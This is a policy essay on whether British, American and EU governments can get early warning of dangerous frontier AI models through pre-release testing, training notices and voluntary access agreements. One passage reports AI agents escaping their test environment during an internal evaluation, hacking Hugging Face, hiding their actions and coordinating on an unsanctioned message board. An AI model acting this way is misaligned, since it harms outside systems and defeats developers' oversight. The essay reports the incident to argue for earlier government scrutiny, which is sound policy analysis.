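# Government access to AI models before release as an early warning

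## What governments want from seeing a model before launch

Some governments test new artificial intelligence (AI) models before the public can use them. AI institutes, government bodies that examine what advanced models can do, run these tests. They concentrate on frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. To test a model early, an institute needs pre-deployment access, which is permission to use the model before its general release. Only the developer, the company that trains the model and decides when to release it, can grant this access. Governments hope it will give ministers early warning, before launch, of a dangerous capability such as the ability to break into the networks of hospitals or banks.

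British ministers had reason to ask for access to models before launch in the autumn of 2026. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a committee of MPs that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks that month than in the previous six months combined, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). Because the figure is for reports, part of the rise may come from victims learning to recognise when an attack uses AI. Burnham also did not name the models the attackers had used, and without their names nobody can tell whether a test before launch would have caught the problem.

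In October the government announced plans to better protect hospitals, utilities and other essential services against AI-related risks (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). The announcement warned that a major incident involving AI agents, which are models that carry out complex tasks with little human supervision, could unfold faster and more widely than the emergencies governments have prepared for. If so, a minister who hears of the danger only after launch may have very little time to act.

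### From training to launch

Developers train a model in stages before releasing it. In pretraining, the developer adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until the model predicts a huge body of text and other data well. In post-training, the developer trains it further on worked examples, ratings of its answers, and tasks such as coding problems where a computer can check the result. Post-training teaches the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse some requests, and it can also make the model much more capable. The developer saves versions of the model, called checkpoints, throughout training. An outside tester who receives an early checkpoint may therefore be testing a weaker model than the one that is eventually released.

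Internal use often begins during post-training. Staff write code with the model, run experiments with it and test how far it gets against practice targets. The developer may then give it to trusted partners, selected organisations that receive a model before everyone else, often so that they can find and fix their own security flaws before attackers have the same tool. General release is the day the public or any paying customer can first use the model. Developers don't have to follow this order, and can skip the partners or keep training a model after launch.

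"Pre-deployment" usually means before general release, not before anyone uses the model. *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published by the US institute's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 under which government could evaluate models "before they are publicly available". A model can meet that description after the company has used it internally for months. The convention makes some sense, since the number of people who could misuse a model jumps on launch day, and launch is often the only date in the sequence that outsiders can observe.

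But a model can cause harm before it launches. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a briefing for British MPs, describes how agents running on an OpenAI model escaped their testing environment during an internal evaluation, reached the internet, hacked the machine-learning company Hugging Face and took steps to conceal what they had done. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister in September that this happened in July 2026 and that the agents had coordinated through an unsanctioned message board. Her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), asked whether the companies' voluntary commitments were still enough. Because the harm occurred during the developer's own testing, a government check that only has to finish before launch could easily have come too late to prevent it.

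### The two institutes

Britain and the United States both announced their institutes in November 2023, around the British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Both institutes have since changed their names, which makes older documents confusing. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, according to a note on its *Fourth progress report*. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", and by early November CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In December the change in wording still confused some agencies, as Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes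 confusion among federal agencies*.

The British institute's main job is to test new models before and after release. CAISSI has a wider brief. It leads unclassified evaluations of national security risks, giving priority to cyber-attacks and biological and chemical weapons. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it also assesses foreign systems, tracks international competition and represents American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. Its staff therefore have to divide their time between early warning and these other duties.

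The US centre has a small budget of $10 million a year, about one-eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. The centre had no permanent leader in November, and two former government officials told the Associated Press that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. DSIT (2025), then the British science and technology department, published a budget for the British institute of £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the next four years, which it described as enough to maintain current operations. At about $1.33 to the pound, £60 million is eight times the US centre's budget. That ratio may already be out of date, because HM Treasury, the finance ministry, promised the institute an additional £120 million in October 2026, equal to two years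 of the planned budget, but did not specify the period it would cover (*Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026).

The British institute has also moved closer to the prime minister. In July 2026 the government broke up DSIT and transferred the institute to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026).

Neither institute can block a release. The functions NIST lists for CAISI, the American institute, include making voluntary agreements with developers and leading evaluations, but not blocking releases. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) states that the British institute "is not a regulator", and that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access to new models before release nor any action when the institute and a company disagree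 about safety. The committee found ten gaps in the British framework, including the lack of any legal right to see a model, weak controls on internal use before release, and the lack of a power to restrict or halt deployment.

British ministers have not filled those gaps with law. The Labour Party promised binding rules for the most powerful models in its 2024 manifesto, but had not legislated for them by October 2026, as Rough notes. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets ministers make some regulations on AI safety, mainly to address illegal AI-generated content, but they had not used that power by then. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, appealed to developers that month not to release systems whose risks they could not adequately control, but developers could decline.

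The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argued that giving the testing institute regulatory powers would threaten its standing as a trusted, independent technical body. This is plausible, because a developer that hands over a model voluntarily may become more guarded once the testers can punish it. But the objection only concerns who should hold the power to stop a release. The Commons committee wants the government, accountable to Parliament, to decide what risk is acceptable, and ministers could hold that power while the testing institute continued to supply the evidence.

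The European Union relies more on law. Under the AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office supervises the makers of general-purpose models.

### Usable warning time

Since neither institute can hold a model back, the value of its warning depends heavily on the calendar. The testing window is the number of days between the testers' first working access and the release that the access is meant to precede. A minister does not get all of those days. What is left for acting is the usable warning time:

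**usable warning time = testing window − (set-up + testing + analysis + briefing)**

Set-up is the time it takes to connect the model to the institute's test software and make sure it runs properly. Testing is the time spent running the experiments. Analysis is the time staff spend working out what the results mean, including whether a low score reflects a weak model or a faulty test. Briefing covers everything from writing up the finding to presenting it to someone who can make a decision. All four are measured in calendar days, and days when two steps overlap count once.

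The warning succeeds only if

**usable warning time > response time**

where response time is how long it takes to do something useful about the danger. It varies a great deal with the response. Asking a developer to postpone a launch may take one conversation, if the developer agrees. Getting hospitals to repair a weakness in their networks means finding the affected machines, preparing a fix and installing it in many places without interrupting care. So the same finding, on the same day, can be early enough for the first response and far too late for the second. If the usable warning time comes out negative, the minister learns of the danger after launch.

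More testing usually makes a finding more reliable, but under the formula each extra day of testing leaves one day less to act. Testers can reduce this delay by reporting an alarming result as soon as they have it, without waiting for the full set of experiments. Early reports are more likely to be false alarms, though, and a minister who has asked one company to delay a product for nothing may be slower to ask the next.

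The right end date for the window also depends on the danger. If criminals might get hold of the model, the window can reasonably end at general release. If the danger is what trusted partners might do with the model, or that a thief might steal it from one of them, the window has to end at the earlier release to partners. If the danger arises in internal use, as in the Hugging Face case, testing may start too late. A warning before launch matters more for models with open weights, which anyone can download, because the developer can't recall the copies. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can add a filter after launch or withdraw the model, so a late warning still has some value.

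Even with enough time, an early warning helps only if the finding is right and somebody is willing and able to act on it.

### Warning, repair and public information

Early warning is one of three purposes that the same tests can serve. Another is to help the developer improve its safeguards, the refusals and filters that keep users from misusing a model. The British institute passes its findings to companies for this purpose, as the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* describes. These findings have to reach the developer's engineers, but not necessarily ministers. The deadline is also less strict, because a better filter is still useful a month after launch.

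The two purposes can require different versions of the model. Testers look for holes in the safeguards by attacking the version that customers will get. To learn what the model can do, they want a reduced-safeguard version, with refusals or filters weakened or removed, because a refusal tells them little about the ability behind it. US developers frequently supply such versions, according to NIST's May announcement. An institute with few staff and a short testing window may have to choose which purpose to pursue first, and working on the filters can take time away from the early-warning work.

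The third purpose is to inform the public. In the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, Jade Leung, the British institute's chief technology officer, described the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* as the most robust public evidence on AI capabilities from any government body so far. Such evidence helps voters, researchers and businesses long after the models it covers have gone on sale. In the United States, Congress began asking in August 2026 why CAISI had stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain systems performed. The centre still does some work in public, and NIST is taking comments until February 2027 on its draft guidance for measuring how much AI adds to what people can do.

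An assessment can serve one of these purposes without serving another. The centre assessed GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released with open weights on 16 June 2026. Assessing a model that is already free to download can tell the public and the government a good deal about Chinese capabilities, but any warning comes after the launch. In principle, a minister could also receive a confidential briefing in time while the public learns nothing.

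A warning can also be too general to help anyone prepare for a particular launch. The day before Burnham spoke to MPs, the AI Security Institute wrote to him that, on the current course, AI capabilities might outrun people's ability to oversee and control them. The letter may well shape national policy, but the passages Burnham read out named no model or release date, so a hospital or bank could not learn from them what to prepare for or by when.

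American officials have rarely described their tests as a way to get early warning by a set date. In a March presentation, NIST (2026) listed CAISI's focus areas as the adoption and international position of American AI, competition with China, secure deployment and protection from adversaries. The May announcement came closer, listing "a clear understanding in government of AI capabilities" among the aims of the agreements, along with information-sharing and voluntary product improvements. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. The announcement did not give the dates of the findings or the launches, which are needed to judge whether the evaluations provided early warning.

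## Hearing about a model while it is being trained

A government can learn that a model is coming long before there is anything to test. Developers rarely have a version worth testing until pretraining is well advanced, but they can file a training notice as soon as they plan a large training run. A training notice is a report to government that such a run is planned, under way or finished. Because developers have to reserve chips and settle the size of a run before it begins, they can report its scale months before they know how good the model will be.

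A training notice lets people do some of the work before the testing window opens, though it doesn't lengthen the window. An institute that expects a new model in spring can hire specialists and adapt its test software over the winter, so it spends less of the window on set-up. A ministry can also start on slow responses, such as repairing weak hospital networks, although nobody will have measured the model's abilities yet.

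The United States and the European Union both chose which models to cover by setting a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a duty applies. Computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication. The thresholds are written as powers of ten, where 10^25 is a 1 followed by 25 zeros and 10^26 is ten times as much. Britain has no comparable law, so its ministers depend on what developers choose to tell them.

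### The American duty, 2023 to 2025

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 gave the commerce secretary 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models", or that showed an intent to. The term covered large general-purpose models that could perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Companies had to report, on an ongoing basis, any current or planned training, who held the model's weights and how they protected them, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws and dangerous abilities (Federal Register, 2023). Until NIST issued guidance on such tests, companies had to include the results of any they had run on certain dangers, including biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and a model's ability to copy itself,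 but the order did not itself require them to run those tests. Officials would therefore have heard about a company's plan to train a model before they heard about any dangers it had found.

Until the Commerce Department wrote its own technical definition, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. Anyone who acquired or built a very large computing cluster also had to report where it was and how powerful it was.

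Biden's 2023 order required these reports under the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets a president demand information from industry to make sure it can supply the national defence, so he did not need a new law. Section 4.2 of the order gave officials no means of stopping a training run. The legal basis also affected how the department justified the reporting duty. In its proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024), the department argued that officials needed the information to judge whether to stimulate the development of such models for defence, and whether the models were reliable and secure enough for military products. The last reason it gave was the danger that adversaries or terrorists might use them.

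The duty took effect in January 2024. *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024) reported that companies had by then agreed on categories of safety test but did not have to follow a common standard. Two companies could therefore send in results that officials could not reliably compare. On 26 January, two days before the 90-day deadline, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified as developing or planning such models.

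The public knows very little about how the companies answered. The Defense Production Act bars officials from publishing such answers unless the president decides that secrecy would harm the national defence. BIS estimated in September 2024 that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models or clusters, and that the threshold for models was higher than the compute behind "all or virtually all models in use". If so, the survey probably collected more about plans and security arrangements than about runs that had already passed 10^26.

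BIS then proposed to replace the one-off survey with quarterly notices. Under the rule it published for comment on 11 September 2024, a company would have had to email the bureau by 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October each year if it was conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations or planned to within six months. BIS would then have sent detailed questions, which the company would have had 30 calendar days to answer.

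Under quarterly reporting, officials would have heard about a training run six months before it began at best, and after it ended at worst. Suppose a company decided on 16 April to train a model, started on 1 May and finished 29 days later. Its notice would have been due on 15 July, 46 days after the run ended, and the earliest deadline for its detailed answers would have been in the middle of August. Few companies plan a run of that size in two weeks, but a company could well enlarge a smaller run at short notice, and officials might not have learned of the change for three months.

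The department never finalized the rule. President Trump rescinded Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Executive Order 14409, which he signed in June 2026, invites developers to let the government examine new models for 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. Developers can decline. If they agree, the government sees a model weeks before release, much later than a notice of a training plan would have arrived.

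### The European duty

Article 52 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2025. It requires a developer to notify the European Commission of any general-purpose model with "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Nobody can measure a model's capabilities before it exists, so the Act presumes that a model has them if its training takes more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the American figure. A developer can use its notice to argue that its model is an exception, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains, but it must still meet the extra duties for such models unless the Commission agrees.

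The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the developer to send the notice without delay, and at the latest two weeks after the condition "is met or it becomes known that it will be met". The second half of that phrase matters most for early warning, because a company that has reserved enough chips for a run of 10^26 FLOP already knows that it will pass 10^25. The Commission also reads the Act this way. It expects developers to estimate their compute before the main pretraining run begins, and to notify within two weeks if the estimate is over the threshold. If the estimate is under, they have to keep tracking the total and notify once they learn that it will go over. This reading guides the Commission's enforcement but does not bind the EU's Court of Justice, which makes the final decision on what the Act means.

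The European Commission asks for a short training notice that gives the estimated compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and the method used to estimate it. The estimate may be off by as much as 30%. The Commission does not list a planned release date among the details it asks for.

The duty is also less certain for a model its developer intends to keep for itself. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A company could argue that a model built only for its own researchers falls outside Article 52 until the company decides to sell it. But the Commission treats a model as on the market if a company uses it in internal processes essential to a product or service for others. Whether that covers a model that writes the company's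 code or runs its experiments is open to dispute. The Hugging Face attack began with internal use.

The Commission has not published the number of notices it has received. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, by the European Commission, states only that its AI Office has received information from developers since August 2025 and held technical discussions with them. In March, an AI Office official said that some smaller companies had been forthcoming but that the larger ones had been hesitant to share information, as Bertuzzi (2026) reported for the news service MLex. The example given was a summary of training data, so the complaint may not extend to training notices. If it does, the AI Office is missing information from the companies most likely to train a frontier model.

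Developers had little to fear then, because the Commission could not fine them until 2 August 2026. It can now impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also designate a model that the developer has failed to report. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after gaining these powers.

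### How quickly a run passes the threshold

The time a run takes to reach a threshold depends on the number of chips, their top speed and the share of that speed the developer manages to use:

**time to threshold = threshold ÷ (chips × FLOP per second per chip × utilisation)**

A cluster of 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 FLOP per second, would perform 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second at 40% utilisation. It would reach 10^25 FLOP after 250,000 seconds, or about 2.9 days, and 10^26 after about 29 days. The cluster's theoretical maximum is 10^20 FLOP per second, the level above which Order 14110 required the owner to report the cluster itself. That report could have given an earlier warning than a report on the training run, since a company has to acquire its chips before it can train on them.

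Suppose pretraining on this cluster lasts 90 days and uses about 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP, and the developer spends another 60 days on post-training and preparing the launch. General release then comes 150 days after training starts, and how much of that period the government can use depends on when it receives notice.

| When the notice arrives | Days left before release, 10^25 threshold | Days left before release, 10^26 threshold |
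|---|---|---|
| The day training starts | 150 | 150 |
| The moment the run passes the threshold | 147 | 121 |
| Two weeks after it passes the threshold | 133 | 107 |

With the European threshold, the run crosses the line after only three days, so most of the delay in giving notice comes from the two-week allowance. Waiting for the run to cross the line causes most of the delay with the American threshold. Even the latest notice in the table arrives more than three months before release, much longer than the 30 days that Order 14409 offers for examining a model.

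A cluster of 10,000 of the same chips would need 29 days to reach the lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP. A million chips would reach it in about seven hours and complete the whole 90-day run in nine days, so a notice sent two weeks after the crossing would arrive after pretraining had finished. As clusters grow, a deadline that counts from the crossing gives less notice of the end of training, so the duty to report a run in advance becomes more valuable.

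### How long real models took to reach the public

Developers seldom publish training dates, but a few older cases allow a check on the assumed 60 days. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, according to its system card, and released it on 14 March 2023, 195 to 225 days later. A government that heard about the model only when training ended would still have had more than six months before its release.

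Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters, reached the public faster. Meta announced on 18 April 2024 that it was still training the model and released the weights on 23 July, 96 days later. By Meta's figures, the training took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and 30.84 million chip-hours, on up to 16,000 chips at once. The run must have lasted at least 80 days, and at a steady pace it would have passed 10^25 FLOP after about three weeks. If Article 52 had applied at the time, Meta would have had to notify the Commission no later than two weeks after that, before the run was half finished.

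xAI took much less time over Grok 3. Elon Musk, who runs the company, announced in early January 2025 that pretraining was complete, and xAI released the model on 17 February, about six weeks later. The research group Epoch AI estimated that the model took more than 10^26 FLOP to train. If so, xAI carried out the pretraining while Order 14110 was still in force, and it was exactly the kind of run that the American duty was meant to catch. Any report xAI made to BIS would have been confidential.

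Across three models from 2022 to 2025, the gap between the end of pretraining and release ranged from about six weeks to more than six months. Three models are too few to establish a trend, and companies may work differently now. But officials who know only when a run will end cannot predict the release date to within several months, so they would have to keep asking for updates.

A single notice may also cover several releases, because the Commission treats everything a developer builds from one large pretraining run as the same model, including improved versions released later. A developer can therefore release a first version, do another round of post-training, and release a much more capable version without having to submit a second training notice.

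### What compute predicts

The best argument for paying attention to compute is that larger training runs have generally produced more capable models, in a fairly regular pattern. Researchers call this pattern a scaling law, which relates the amount of compute, data and parameters to the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. OpenAI used the pattern to forecast GPT-4's performance before training had finished. Its technical report describes an accurate prediction of the final loss from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the compute. The company also predicted GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth.

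However, loss only measures how well a model predicts text, and a minister can't tell from a small improvement in it whether the model has become able to break into a bank's computers. OpenAI acknowledged in the same report that some abilities remained hard to forecast. Its forecasts also relied on a series of smaller models built with the same methods, and officials don't have those models. A government that receives a single compute figure can tell that a model will probably be among the strongest, but not which dangerous tasks it will be able to do.

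Post-training makes the forecast harder still. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1-Zero, which it had made from an existing base model by reinforcement learning. In this method the model attempts problems, a program checks the answers, and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. The model's score on a demanding American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. DeepSeek later reported that this training took about 101,000 chip-hours, less than 4% of the roughly 2.8 million used for the base model. The gain may be smaller in fields such as biology, where answers are harder to check than in mathematics. Many hacking tasks are easy to check, because a program can verify whether the attack worked.

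The base model itself would not have triggered a notice in either jurisdiction, although it was then among the best models with open weights. A standard estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, the word fragments a model learns from. DeepSeek's base model uses 37 billion parameters at a time and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. That is about a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American one.

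Better algorithms have a similar effect over time. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. If that rate held from October 2023, when Biden signed his order, to October 2026, the requirement halved four and a half times. If a model needed 10^26 FLOP (the American threshold) in October 2023, matching its abilities three years later would take only about 4.4 × 10^24, less than half the European threshold.

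Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a large one, can produce a capable model with comparatively little compute. The Commission lets developers leave the larger model's training out of the smaller model's compute total, but they must count the compute that generated the training examples, unless those examples are public. A company that improves another company's model becomes responsible for it under the Act only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning, at under 4%, would have been far below that threshold.

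In late 2024 and early 2025, some researchers concluded from press reports that companies were struggling to improve their models through larger pretraining runs, and that rules built around such runs would soon miss the most important progress. Others disagreed. Two years later, large pretraining runs still matter to at least one leading company. In November 2026, Anthropic described its next run as the start of its next generation of models. The government would learn from a training notice that this generation had begun, but would miss much of what happens to it afterwards.

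### Whether to keep the thresholds

Developers can calculate compute in advance, which gives it a practical advantage over every rival measure. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) recommended using it as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, and relying on other evidence to decide what to do. The filter also creates little work for companies. BIS expected its reporting rule to take all the companies together about 5,000 hours a year. Those companies were large and rich, and a start-up can't pass 10^26 FLOP by accident.

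*On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) argues that the link between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, so a fixed number will soon pick out the wrong models. Part of this has happened with the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models were likely to pass it in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the figure, which dates from 2023, but the Commission had not committed to doing so. The Commission has the power to change the threshold. It can also draw on reports by experts whom its science service, the Joint Research Centre, brought together, including one on compute thresholds (JRC, 2025).

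How serious this is depends on what the threshold triggers. If developers who pass it only have to email the government, that favours a low threshold, because thirty unnecessary notices do little harm and one missing notice could leave officials unprepared. In the EU, however, the same 10^25 FLOP also triggers duties to test the model, reduce its risks and protect it from theft. Raising the figure would spare developers of ordinary models those duties, but the Commission would no longer hear about some of those models in advance. Setting one threshold for the notice and a higher one for the other duties would avoid this trade-off.

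Lowering the threshold would cover more of the small but capable models, but would also produce many more notices. A threshold of 10^24 FLOP would have covered DeepSeek's base model. But no single threshold for total compute will help with a model that becomes dangerous through a few weeks of reinforcement learning.

The United States has moved towards measuring capability directly. Under Order 14409, officials use a classified test of cyber skills to decide whether a system is a covered frontier model, the category eligible for early government review. The test measures something much closer to what ministers care about than a count of operations does. But it can only be run on a model that already exists, so it can't trigger a notice before training.

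### Adding forecasts and reports during training

Governments could make training notices more informative by asking developers what they expect the model to be able to do. The EU already asks for something similar when a developer argues that its model should be exempt from the extra duties. The developer has to supply the benchmark results it has achieved or forecast, for example by extrapolating from smaller models. A developer that accepts the duties can send little more than a compute figure, so the Commission may get no capability forecast from a company that expects to build the strongest model in the world.

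Requiring every developer to provide a forecast would close that gap. For example, a developer could state the score it expects on a standard set of hacking tasks, with a range, and the government could compare that forecast with the finished model's score. After a few models, officials would know whose forecasts to trust. But developers would have reasons to forecast low scores, since an alarming forecast invites scrutiny. Even an honest forecast can be wrong, particularly for abilities that depend on post-training the company has not yet designed.

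Reports during training would rely less on prediction. *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks* (Shevlane et al., 2023) proposed that developers look for warning signs in smaller models before a big run, then test the big model at regular intervals as they train it. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, called for tests at least every time the model's effective compute grew fourfold, a measure that accounts for better algorithms as well as more computation. Both documents were mainly about what the company should do, but a government could ask for the test results.

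On the cluster of 100,000 chips, reports at 10^25 FLOP and at each fourfold increase would be due on about days 3, 12 and 46 of training. The last would arrive 44 days before the end of pretraining, and 104 days before release if the final stages took 60 days. That would leave time to respond to an alarming result. A reassuring result would be much less useful, because a checkpoint from the middle of pretraining has not gone through post-training. Reporting would have to continue into that stage, where fourfold steps are too coarse because DeepSeek's reinforcement learning, for example, would have fallen entirely between two reports.

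More detailed reports also create a security problem. A file showing when each leading company will finish its next model, and how capable it expects the model to be, would be valuable to competitors and foreign intelligence services. BIS called the information collected under its simpler scheme "extremely sensitive" and asked the public how to store it.

### A voluntary notice from Anthropic

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay that amounted to a training notice. It was a sequel to a September essay that had called for a slowdown in AI development, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Amodei wrote that Anthropic had postponed the pretraining of its next model "by at least six weeks, from November to January" (quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*,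 StanislavKrym, 2026). The delay was mainly to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as its developers intend. He wrote that no safety or security incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company was also moving more than 100 technical staff from work on advancing its models to projects including alignment.

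This gave every government at least a month's notice of the start of a frontier training run. If the run begins on 1 January 2027 and follows the 150-day timetable used above, the model will be released at the end of May, six months after the essay. That date depends entirely on the timetable, because the passage did not include the amount of compute, the length of the run or a release date.

Outsiders can't easily check the announcement either. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining one set of models and planned to spend the interval on post-training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a public deception. That may be right, but a government with a right to ask questions would not have to wait for an employee to come forward.

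The announcement also shows how quickly a training notice can go out of date. If the American rule had survived and the run had been large enough to count, Anthropic would have had until 15 October to report a run planned for November. Its next quarterly notice, with the new date, would not have been due until 15 January, 46 days after Amodei told the public.

Voluntary notice worked faster here because Anthropic had a reason to publicise the change. It was asking others to slow down, and the delay showed that it was willing to accept some of the disadvantage itself. Amodei described six weeks as very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that had decided to start six weeks early would have had a reason to keep quiet, and an early start, unlike a delay, would leave a government with less time to prepare.

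## The access agreements and what they promise

Officials learn from a training notice that a model is coming, but an AI institute needs the model itself to run tests. In Britain and the United States, institutes get models mainly through voluntary agreements with developers, and outsiders know the terms largely from speeches, press releases and a few published memoranda. These sources often mention access before release, but none gives a minimum number of days for it.

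### Bletchley Park, November 2023

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, closed the Bletchley Park summit on 2 November 2023 by announcing a "landmark agreement" to test new models before release. Sunak said in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023) that until then only the companies developing the models had tested them for safety. Ten countries and the European Union took part in the session on testing, along with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI.

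The written agreement was weaker than the speech. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the British chair's statement of what the session had agreed, records that participants "recognised the importance of" bringing governments and developers together to collaborate on testing. They also acknowledged that tests for harmful capabilities "should be conducted before and after those models are deployed". No company promised to hand over a particular model or to do so by a set point before launch, so a developer could have kept to the wording by letting testers in the evening before a release.

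Under the statement, each government also accepted a growing role in seeing that outsiders tested the frontier models developed on its own territory. Most of the companies present were American, so the United States had the largest role. Governments planned to share results, where they could do so safely, with other countries where a model "will be deployed". Under that wording, a country could receive results before the model was released there, but the plan set no deadline for sharing them.

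Sunak also welcomed the companies' agreement to "deepen the privileged access that the UK has to their models", but he did not describe the terms.

Some of those present had reservations. The UK government's own press release, *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, quoted Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, as saying that voluntary commitments "will not be meaningful without more accountability". Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group, praised the testing commitments but feared that a handful of companies would tighten their hold on the economy, according to Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023). China had signed a general declaration on AI the day before but did not attend the second day or join the testing agreement, Rappler reported.

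### The American agreements

Ten months later, on 29 August 2024, the US institute announced memoranda of understanding, which are written records of what the parties intend to do, with OpenAI and Anthropic. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described them as not legally binding. Each memorandum "establishes the framework" for the institute "to receive access to major new models" before and after their public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the company's deal as "pre-release testing of our future models" in a post quoted in SC Magazine's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST's AI Safety Institute*.

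Two terms in the announcement are unclear. A "framework" for access could be a firm promise to supply every important model, or a procedure for negotiating access each time. NIST did not define "major", so a company might treat more post-training on an existing model as a routine update, even if the model had become much better at hacking.

The institute planned to use its access for joint research and to suggest safety improvements to the companies, working closely with its British counterpart. These plans are mostly about fixing problems in the models. The announcement contains nothing about warning the rest of the government.

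In May 2026 the centre, by then called CAISI, added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Meta had taken part at Bletchley but appears in neither American announcement. CAISI also renegotiated its older agreements to reflect the commerce secretary's instructions and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson confirmed that the partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic are "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs", according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The 2024 announcement was about safety research, while the 2026 one put more weight on national security and the United States' position in international competition.

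The new agreements came out a day after reports that the administration was considering more oversight of AI models, including requiring clearance before release. Companies may have preferred a voluntary agreement to a compulsory one, though negotiations could easily have begun long before those reports.

CAISI's count of more than 40 completed evaluations shows that it was getting models regularly. That is about two evaluations a month if the count began with the August 2024 agreements. But NIST gave the figure right after a sentence about testing both before and after release, so the number of pre-release tests could be much smaller. CAISI may also have evaluated some models more than once.

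Two details in the May announcement matter for the quality of a warning. Developers "frequently" gave CAISI versions of their models with reduced safeguards, though that wording doesn't establish that they had to. The agreements also support testing in classified environments, so officials can test a model on secret material, such as details of weapons or of weaknesses in government networks, without exposing that material. But a classified result is harder to pass on to a hospital or a bank.

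### The British memoranda

Britain and Anthropic signed the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (UK government, 2025) on 14 February 2025. The memorandum is mainly about opportunities, and Anthropic described its focus as helping people in Britain find and use government information and services online with its model Claude. On testing, according to Silicon UK's *UK Government Partners Anthropic AI To Improve Public Services*, Anthropic and the government agreed to continue their research collaboration, through the AI Security Institute, on the capabilities and security risks of AI systems.

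The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities*, from July 2025, goes a little further. In section 4, the two sides agree to work together to understand and reduce security risks. This work "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information and efforts to deepen knowledge "across government" of what models can do. OpenAI described the memorandum's contents as "non-binding commitments to explore".

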